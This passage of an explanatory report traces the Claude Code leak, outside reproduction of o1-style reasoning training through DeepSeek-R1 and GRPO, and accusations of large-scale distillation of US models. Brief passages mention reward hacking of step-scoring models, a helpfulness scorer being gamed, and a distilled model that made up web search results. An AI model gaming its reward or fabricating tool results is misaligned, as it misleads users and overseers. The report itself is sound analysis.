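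The size of the secret did not protect it, and within hours developers had copied and dissected the code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Anthropic responded with copyright claims. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* adds that Anthropic quickly narrowed its claims to just under a hundred copies. By then a rewritten version named Claw-Code was circulating. Heise attributes it to a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, who had help from Codex, OpenAI's competing coding tool. Its creators maintain that it contains none of Anthropic's files. Copyright protects the wording of code and not the methods in it, so it is unclear whether a machine translation infringes. Trade secret law may not help Anthropic much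 either, because the Supreme Court said in *Kewanee* that it does not protect against discovery through accidental disclosure.

How much rivals gained is less clear. Barbaste and colleagues cite a harness of about 100 lines whose developers report scores on a standard programming benchmark in the same range as systems a thousand times larger. The figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates, but they suggest that most of the 500,000 lines serve safety, error recovery, cost control and convenience. The know-how also goes out of date quickly. When Barbaste and colleagues re-examined eight harnesses in July 2026, three months after their earlier edition, they had to substantially revise three of their general observations.

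They also found competitors imitating Claude Code over those months. OpenAI's Codex had adopted, word for word, Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, which are points where users can attach their own commands. OpenHands, an open-source rival, had added support for Claude Code's plugin format. This is little evidence that competitors used the leak, because hooks and plugins are meant for users to write. Anyone with the product could see their format and copy it without a leaked file.

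## How outsiders reproduced the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but did not publish the training method. Other labs tried to work it out, some of them in public, and a little over four months later DeepSeek had matched o1 on many tests and published its own method. This case has an unusually complete timeline, with exact public dates for the first press report, the product release, the reproduction and the published method, but not for the discovery inside OpenAI.

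### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

The first outside report came almost ten months before OpenAI released o1. On 22 November 2023, just after Sam Altman's dismissal and return as chief executive, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to OpenAI's board about a project called Q* ("Q-star"). Unnamed sources said the system could solve some maths problems at the level of schoolchildren. On 12 July 2024 Reuters described a reasoning project code-named Strawberry and said it was formerly known as Q*. Neither story explained the method. OpenAI has published no history of the project, so the link between Q* and o1 depends on Reuters's sources. Buck Shlegeris accepts the link, and counts from Q* when he says that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months.

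On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek released a public preview of DeepSeek-R1-Lite and claimed that it matched o1-preview on maths tests. A day later the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab in Seattle, published Tülu 3, a documented post-training recipe whose last stage rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. On 28 November Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 with a paper on its training, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same day. In March a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a system for training models on automatically checked answers, along with its code and data. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version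 of DeepSeek's paper on 17 September 2025, with many details that DeepSeek had left out in January.

| Event | Date | Months since the Q* report | Months since the Strawberry report | Months since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite preview | 20 November 2024 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Tülu 3 | 21 November 2024 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 12.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
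| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| DAPO | March 2025 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| R1 paper in *Nature* | 17 September 2025 | 21.8 | 14.2 | 12.2 |

Assuming OpenAI had the method by the time of the Reuters story, it was alone in having it for about 12 months if DeepSeek's preview counts as a reproduction, or about 14 if only R1 does. Counting from the release of o1-preview instead gives two to four months. R1 is the safer end date, because DeepSeek published no paper with its preview and compared it only with o1-preview, which was weaker than the full o1. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, and DeepSeek compared R1 with a version dated 17 December.

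The start date is less certain. OpenAI must have had something before the story appeared, which would lengthen the period. But a system that solved school maths in 2023 may have lacked parts of the method that later made o1 work, which would shorten it. The end date could also be too late if Google or Anthropic had the method earlier without disclosing it.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI disclosed in its launch post that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results. The training worked on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes to itself on the way to an answer. OpenAI reported that scores kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The post also included eight examples of o1's reasoning.

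OpenAI did not disclose o1's training algorithm, the way it set rewards, the training questions, the model it started from or the amount of compute. It also hid the chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary but paid for the hidden tokens. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the raw reasoning. The hidden text could be valuable even to someone who knew nothing of the method. Epoch AI (2025) observed that a limited amount of further training on reasoning texts is enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner, which would explain why labs keep those texts secret.

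### The wrong guesses

Two ideas dominated early attempts to explain o1. One was explicit search, in which the system builds a tree of reasoning steps and explores its branches, as chess programs do with moves. The other was the process reward model, a second model that scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The two fit together because a search needs a way to tell which branches are worth following. Two days after the Reuters story on Q*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, proposed a combination of this kind in his newsletter, Interconnects. His reasons were that OpenAI researchers had published the best-known work on step-by-step scoring in 2023, along with a large set of human judgments called PRM800K, and that the name Q* reminded people of A*, a classic search algorithm.

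The best record of the guesses comes from a group of researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, who documented their attempt as they went along. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, cover the first 26 days after the launch. They started with OpenAI's eight examples. They counted tokens, lines and recurring words, and found that harder problems got longer reasoning and that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked the points where o1 changed course. Two doctoral students in mathematics then mapped the structure of its reasoning on an equation. The text looked like a walk through a tree, with wrong turns and returns to earlier points, so the team set out to build such trees. It planned or tried four ways of producing "long thoughts" as training data:

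1. Build a tree of reasoning steps, score each step with a process reward model, and write out the search, including its dead ends, as one continuous text.
2. Let the model choose among set actions (continue, backtrack, reflect or stop), and tell it when the tree has failed to reach the answer.
3. Let two copies of a model debate, one reasoning and the other criticising.
4. Ask people to write down everything they think while they solve a problem.

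The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 327 long thoughts that included mistakes and corrections. The model scored about 8 percentage points higher on a set of 500 maths problems than the same model trained on direct solutions. Qin and colleagues named this approach journey learning and considered it the most important part of o1 they had decoded, but wrote that they lacked the evidence to verify their hypotheses about how long thoughts work.

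They correctly described what the reasoning contains, but they were probably wrong about where it comes from, at least if o1 resembles the models that later matched it. They wanted to construct long thoughts and have the model imitate them. DeepSeek found that a model produces such text by itself when rewarded for correct answers.

DeepSeek had tried the same two methods, process reward models and tree search, without success. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports three problems with process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is right, and the model in training learns to exploit the scorer, which researchers call reward hacking. The tree search, modelled on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, faced vastly more possible continuations of a text than there are legal moves in a Go position. When the team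 limited the branches, the search got stuck on poor solutions. It also needed a model that could value half-finished reasoning, which proved difficult to train. Guo and colleagues add that their failures don't rule these methods out.

Other guesses came closer. Jian Hu, an engineer who collected papers on o1 in a public repository, first published his notes on 21 November 2024, when he could use the new Chinese models as clues. Hu (2024) proposed further pretraining, then training on worked examples, then reinforcement learning. The order is roughly right, but the proposal doesn't specify what to reward or how long to continue, which were most of the difficulty.

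### The recipe that worked

DeepSeek's method needs questions with answers that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a numerical result or a programming task with tests. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The current model writes several complete attempts at the same question.
2. A program gives each attempt a score, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the group.
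4. It changes the weights so that the above-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The process repeats with new questions, thousands of times.

The reward depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning, so an attempt that wanders, notices a mistake and recovers gets the same reward as a direct one if it ends with the right answer. In RLHF, the scores come from a model of human preferences, and the main model can learn to raise them without doing better. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that maths and code suit reinforcement learning better than chat does, because their answers are verifiable and preferences are subjective.

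DeepSeek's algorithm for steps 3 and 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. For a question q, the model writes G attempts o₁ to o_G, which get rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are:

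| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

If only the first attempt had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The advantages would then be +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

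The algorithm then looks for weights θ that make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) · Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ) − β·Dᵢ ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1−ε and 1+ε, which limits how much credit one update can get from a good attempt. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, an attempt with an advantage of +1 that has become 1.5 times as likely gets a credit of 1.2 instead of 1.5. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in one of R1's training stages, so credit stopped growing only when an attempt had become 11 times as likely. Guo and colleagues call this setting crucial, because a low limit wastes much of the training signal and a high one can make training unstable.

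The last term keeps the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. Dᵢ is x − log x − 1, where x is the reference copy's probability for the attempt divided by the new model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the new model is half as likely as the reference to produce an attempt, x is 2 and Dᵢ is about 0.31. DeepSeek multiplied Dᵢ by a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the constraint was loose.

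GRPO was probably not the decisive part. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model about as large as the first, which must predict from a partial answer how the whole will turn out. This takes a lot of computation, and the prediction is difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. But when DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO came close to GRPO after the team tuned one of PPO's settings. Lambert argues in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025) that the rewards and the data are key, and that many of the smaller details can be swapped.

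### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first tested whether the loop works alone. It created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had only been pretrained, without showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer between two others. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to keeping to this format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts.

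On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Both accuracy and length jumped when the DeepSeek team raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. Words that signal reflection became five to seven times as common over the run. "Wait", one of the words that Qin and colleagues had counted in o1's examples, hardly appeared in the early steps and became frequent after step 8,000.

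R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and its text was hard to read. R1 therefore went through four stages, again starting from V3's base:

1. The team trained the model on a few thousand worked solutions, mostly cleaned-up output from R1-Zero.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning readable.
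3. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model and about 200,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as writing, and trained the model on both.
4. It ran a shorter round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps, and added rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last 400.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that early rewards come only from fixed rules because reasoning is fragile at first. A model of human preferences is added after the reasoning has settled. When the DeepSeek team used a helpfulness model as the scorer for too long, the scores it gave went up while performance on programming contests went down.

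| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest maths | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, contest maths | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating, programming contests | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
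| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, factual recall | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

(The V3 scores belong to its finished chat version, which is why its AIME score is higher than R1-Zero's starting point.)

R1-Zero had already nearly equalled o1 in contest maths and science, so the extra stages mainly improved programming, readability and instruction following. Epoch AI counted 11 results that DeepSeek quotes for both R1 and o1, with o1 ahead in six. Two of those six are the rating and percentile from the same programming contests, so each model leads on five separate tests. The comparison probably favours R1 a little. DeepSeek chose the tests, and it took o1's numbers from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The AIME problems were also public before DeepSeek finished collecting V3's training text in July 2024.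 The team removed matching passages, including about six million texts in mathematics alone, but admits that this method cannot catch paraphrases. Four days after R1's release, it was also level with o1 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, after the site adjusted for style.

### Two other versions of the idea

Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5 describes much the same solution. Moonshot also rejected tree search, process reward models and a separate value model. It first trained the model on worked examples of long reasoning, as DeepSeek did for R1 but not for R1-Zero, and then rewarded correct final answers. Like DeepSeek's, its algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation and uses a different penalty to keep the model near its previous version.

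Moonshot also rewarded brevity. When the model makes several attempts at a question, the shortest gets a bonus of 0.5, the longest loses 0.5, and the others get something in between, but a wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short. The brevity reward addresses a weakness that Guo and colleagues admit in R1, which sometimes reasons at length about easy questions. Moonshot reported 77.5% on AIME 2024, close to R1 and o1, but did not release the weights.

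Two labs published nearly the same method on the same day, which suggests that it was easy to find by January 2025. But this does not show that they found it independently of each other, because both had seen o1 and read the same literature, and their staff may have talked.

Tülu 3 had the central idea two months earlier and documented it fully. It named the technique reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and applied it after ordinary post-training, which produced a better chat model but not a rival to o1. Lambert reports that the Tülu team usually ran hundreds of steps, and only about 50 on its largest models, while DeepSeek ran thousands. He also suspects that ordinary post-training had taught the models to answer briefly, a habit that reinforcement learning must undo before long reasoning can develop. So a lab could know what to reward and still fail to match o1 if it stopped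 training too early or started from the wrong model.

### How complete the reproduction was

R1 reproduced o1's ability, but it is unknown whether DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's method, because OpenAI has never published it. Lambert noted in January 2025 that, according to rumours, o1 was trained by reinforcement learning without a preliminary stage of worked examples. If so, its training was closer to R1-Zero's than to R1's.

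DeepSeek's recipe also depends heavily on the starting model. Under the advantage formula, a model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁶). If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, the chance is under 2%. Guo and colleagues first tried two small models, a dense one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Training worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, the last being the size of V3.

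Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty is in getting a good, cheap and fast base model. The costs fit that view. DeepSeek says all of R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero, which took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Epoch AI estimated that pretraining V3, R1's base model, cost $5.3 million, about 18 times as much as the reasoning training. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

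The method can also work on smaller models. Guo and colleagues used it to train an existing 7-billion-parameter maths model, Qwen2-Math-7B, and raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the model's ordinary chat version. In March 2025 the SimpleRL-Zoo project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied the method to ten open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of them improved. A small model that is already good at mathematics can apparently learn to reason better this way, but it does not reach o1's level.

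DeepSeek withheld the training questions and the training code. In January it also left out basic settings, so even specialists had to guess. Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts at each, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this was its largest source of uncertainty. The real figures were 32 and 16, which meant 1/128 as many attempts per step. Epoch's cost estimate of about $1 million was only three to four times too high, because it had also greatly overestimated how much useful calculation the chips did per hour.

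The later version of the paper lists 88,000 reasoning questions used in training: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. But at 32 questions a step, R1-Zero saw about 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through its data. That implies a set of about 208,000. Either R1-Zero used more data than the list covers or one of the figures is wrong. Checking the questions would show which, but the paper has only the placeholder "xxx" where it promises a public link to the data. The referees received the data as an attachment, but DeepSeek did not publish it with the article, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

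Outsiders have filled many of these gaps. Eight days after R1's release, Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, announced Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing data and code. It planned to copy R1's smaller models, then repeat the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, and finally run the whole multi-stage recipe. Its best-known results come from the first step, chiefly a set of about 220,000 maths problems with solutions written by R1. Because these results rely on R1's answers, they are not a full reproduction.

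DAPO covered more of the reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek had applied its R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model, and scored 47% on AIME 2024. Starting from the same model, the DAPO team reported slightly over 50% in about half as many steps, and released everything needed to repeat the run. In April, ByteDance researchers passed 60% with VAPO, which restores the separate value model that GRPO had dropped. Six to seven months after o1-preview, the public had a better method than the one in DeepSeek's January paper, at least for a mid-sized model on contest maths.

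Nobody outside DeepSeek seems to have repeated the full run on the 671-billion-parameter model with open data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that other labs' replications make it fairly clear that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance. He was partly responding to the suspicion, which DeepSeek denies, that R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs.

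People who announced an o1 replication often conflated how open their work was with how well their model performed. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) therefore introduced a 100-point checklist of yes-or-no questions that scores only transparency, with 14 points for data. By that standard, Tülu 3 would score well above R1, and R1 would score above Kimi k1.5.

### Was the secret simply that it worked?

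Most of the methods were public before o1. Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and a method called STaR had trained models on their own reasoning whenever it led to a correct answer. Of the reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO was standard and GRPO had been published. Lambert described the first two stages of R1 as scaled-up versions of long-discussed ideas. The public lacked evidence that this simple approach, rather than tree search or step-by-step scoring, would keep improving if someone spent enough on it.

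OpenAI's launch post provided some of that evidence by confirming that reinforcement learning on a chain of thought worked at scale and that more of it gave better results. A research manager deciding whether to commit hundreds of chips needed to know exactly that. The post did not rule out search, as Qin and colleagues' month of work shows. Lambert concluded more generally that new recipes "normally aren’t moats" because a proof of concept or a leak gets the knowledge out.

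The dates support him up to a point. For almost ten months the public had only the name Q* and a claim about school maths, and no lab released a comparable model. Then, within eleven weeks of o1-preview, three groups released reasoning models or a version of the training idea. Better base models could also explain the timing, but DeepSeek had its 230-billion-parameter model in mid-2024 and by its own account the method works on a model of that size, so it could have discovered the method before September. It apparently didn't, which suggests that seeing o1-preview work mattered more than the rumour about Q*.

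DeepSeek may, however, have started before o1-preview was released. Ten weeks is a short time to choose a method, build the software, collect checkable questions, train a model and open it to the public. Guo and colleagues write that they experimented on Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model". The date more likely refers to the Qwen model, which came out in August 2024, because the sentence's stated purpose is to show that the starting model could not have been trained on any of o1's reasoning, and only the model's date matters for that. If it refers to the experiments, DeepSeek was already training models this way before o1-preview, with no more of a hint than the press reports. Dated records of the experiments would settle the question.

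Shlegeris also says he has heard that OpenAI "incorrectly assumed that the other companies knew about this". He names no source, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have confirmed it in public. It is plausible, since labs track each other through gossip and the ingredients were available to everyone. If true, OpenAI kept a secret for months without knowing it had one, and may have thought that releasing o1 would reveal little. The story does not explain why OpenAI hid the chain of thought, but a company could believe that its rivals knew the method and still want to stop them from copying the results.

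The loss of exclusivity showed quickly in prices. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of o1's output, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin, which was easier to sustain while o1 had no close competitor. R1 caught up with o1, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024.

### Reasoning methods since R1

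Since R1, the basic method has become a routine subject of public research. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (May 2025), which proposes another algorithm, cites DAPO, VAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo as earlier work. *RLVE* (2025) automatically generates checkable problems and adjusts their difficulty as the model improves, because questions that are too hard or too easy teach it nothing. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) makes long reasoning more efficient by intervening while the model reasons. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

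Knowledge of how reinforcement learning scales has spread more slowly. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning still had no predictive scaling laws of the kind that pretraining had had since 2020. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments to find some. OpenAI had shown a year earlier that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning, so it presumably had scaling curves of its own. Most university groups could not afford such experiments, whereas a single GRPO run on a small model costs little.

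Frontier labs have also kept quiet about training for longer tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up this kind of reinforcement learning would not by itself bring massive gains. If so, rivals could learn this only by spending the money to try it themselves, because no product would reveal it. He also says he still does not know how the best current models combine training on visible answers with training that affects the chain of thought. Even so, he suspected in May 2026 that the labs held fewer secrets as important as o1's method than they once had. His main reason is that open-weight models, whose developers publish much of how they use reinforcement learning, stay fairly close behind the closed ones.

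## Copying a model's ability from its answers

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Labs routinely use this technique, called distillation, to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model.

### What passes to the student

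Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The developer puts questions to the teacher, collects its answers, throws out the wrong ones where it can check them, and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. At each token the student's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If the teacher wrote "wait" and the student gave it a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0. Raising that probability to 50% cuts the loss to 0.69. After enough examples, the student writes "wait" in roughly the places where the teacher would.

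A lab that distils its own model can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, say 60% for "wait", 30% for "so" and 10% spread over the others, and can train the student to match them all at once. A copier who has only the finished text sees one word at each position and must infer the probabilities from many answers, which is one reason copying takes so many questions.

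The student model learns the format and length of the teacher's answers, the order in which the teacher takes steps, its habit of checking its work, and whatever knowledge the answers contain. The answers don't reveal the training procedure behind these habits. For example, a copier could not learn from o1's answers what OpenAI had rewarded, how long it had trained the model, or which approaches had failed first.

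A teacher can grade answers as well as supply examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, as the scorer in reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against set criteria. Labs can also collect tens of thousands of new training tasks from a teacher. A copier that does both runs its own training loop but gets two of the expensive parts, the questions and the scorer, from someone else.

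Even plain examples can help a lab start its own reinforcement learning, since a model learns nothing from a question it fails on every attempt. If imitating a teacher raised a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in ten, its chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts would rise from under 2% to 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The model could then improve by trial and error, perhaps beyond its teacher.

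### The o1 distillation experiment

Qin and colleagues spent a month trying to work out OpenAI's method, then took what they called the "shortcut" and trained a model on o1's answers. Their second paper is dated 25 November 2024, ten and a half weeks after the release of o1-preview. They collected olympiad-level maths problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lengthen the existing solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, Alibaba's open-weight maths model with 72 billion parameters, on these solutions to get it used to the format, and then on "tens of thousands" of long solutions written by o1. They trained the final model by imitation alone, without tree search or reinforcement learning.

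| Model | AIME 2024, problems solved | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 72-billion-parameter model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

The team's headline was that the student surpassed o1-preview on AIME, but it did so by one problem. At this success rate, luck typically moves a score by two or three problems out of 30, so the two models were about level. A caption calls the student the "distilled O1-mini model", so its teacher seems to have been o1-mini, a smaller model than o1-preview that was better at these problems. If so, the teacher solved 21 problems and the student 13. The results also don't include a score for Qwen2.5-Math-72B before the training, so they don't show how much o1's answers added to a model that was already good at maths.

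In a second test with much less data, the researchers picked about 5,000 of the distilled solutions, translated them into Chinese, and trained a general chat model on the resulting 10,750 examples in both languages. The examples were all about mathematics, but the model got better at other things. Three experts rated its answers to planning questions at 88.0 out of 100 on one set, up from 81.6, and at 87.2 on another, up from 77.2. Its factual accuracy did not improve, staying at about 10.5% on SimpleQA and falling from 69.1% to 62.7% on a Chinese test. In some answers the model described searching the web, which it could not do, and made up the results. The examples had taught it a way of working through questions, but had not given it the knowledge or tools to do so reliably. Its score also fell from 92% to 86.5% on one of three safety tests.

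Qin and colleagues warned that a student model can never truly surpass its teacher, which holds for imitation alone but is too strong for a lab that adds its own reinforcement learning. They also feared that groups that got good scores easily would stop building their own training systems, and so could fall further behind in technique even as the gap in scores narrowed. They suspected that many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it. Their own paper argues for openness, but they explain in a footnote that OpenAI's terms of use kept them from fully disclosing their distillation.

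The same paper contains good evidence that a model's answers don't reveal the methods behind it. After matching o1-preview on two maths tests, the team still believed that o1's breakthrough probably came partly from "search optimization". Two months later, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI matched o1 without any search.

### The accusations

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models and of using new methods to get past OpenAI's defences.

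Google published its accusation on the same day and named no company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected Gemini's hidden reasoning. It attributes such attempts in general to researchers and private companies worldwide.

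In the most detailed accusation, made on 23 February, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It added a fourth lab in June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington-area think tank.

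| Lab accused | Exchanges alleged | Disclosed | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, grading, safe answers on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

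SCSP points out that these counts come from the accuser and that nobody has independently verified them. They are also a poor guide to how much each lab gained. DeepSeek's count is by far the smallest, but it is 14 times the 10,750 examples that changed a model's behaviour in the o1 experiment.

In September, three US security agencies went further than the companies had. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese developers (the four above, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu) and calls distillation "the core" of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained from American models.

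The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but as written the list can't support the claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 this way. Yusuf Mahmood also made that claim in written testimony for a House hearing in April, stating that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". He cited a DeepSeek paper about its use of external data, but that data need not include another lab's answers.

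### The replies

During peer review of its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek told the referees that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model, like most language models, had trained on web text, including whatever AI-generated text was there. Huan Sun, an outside researcher, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told the magazine he could not be completely sure, but thought DeepSeek's training method was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples.

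DeepSeek's denial covers only the use of reasoning examples from OpenAI's models to train R1. It does not address other labs' models, the use of a model as a grader, or anything DeepSeek trained later. DeepSeek could therefore have told the referees the truth and still have done what Anthropic alleges.

Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits architectural changes, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Both could be true, since a new architecture mainly affects pretraining and a teacher's answers mainly affect post-training.

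The best evidence that the practice is common comes from Chinese researchers themselves. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, draws on more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other records. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers describe using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, scoring and refining it, and training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, a university team and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents. These papers show that researchers distil American models openly, as a normal technique, but they are not evidence of the covert campaigns that Anthropic describes.

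### What governments and labs have done since

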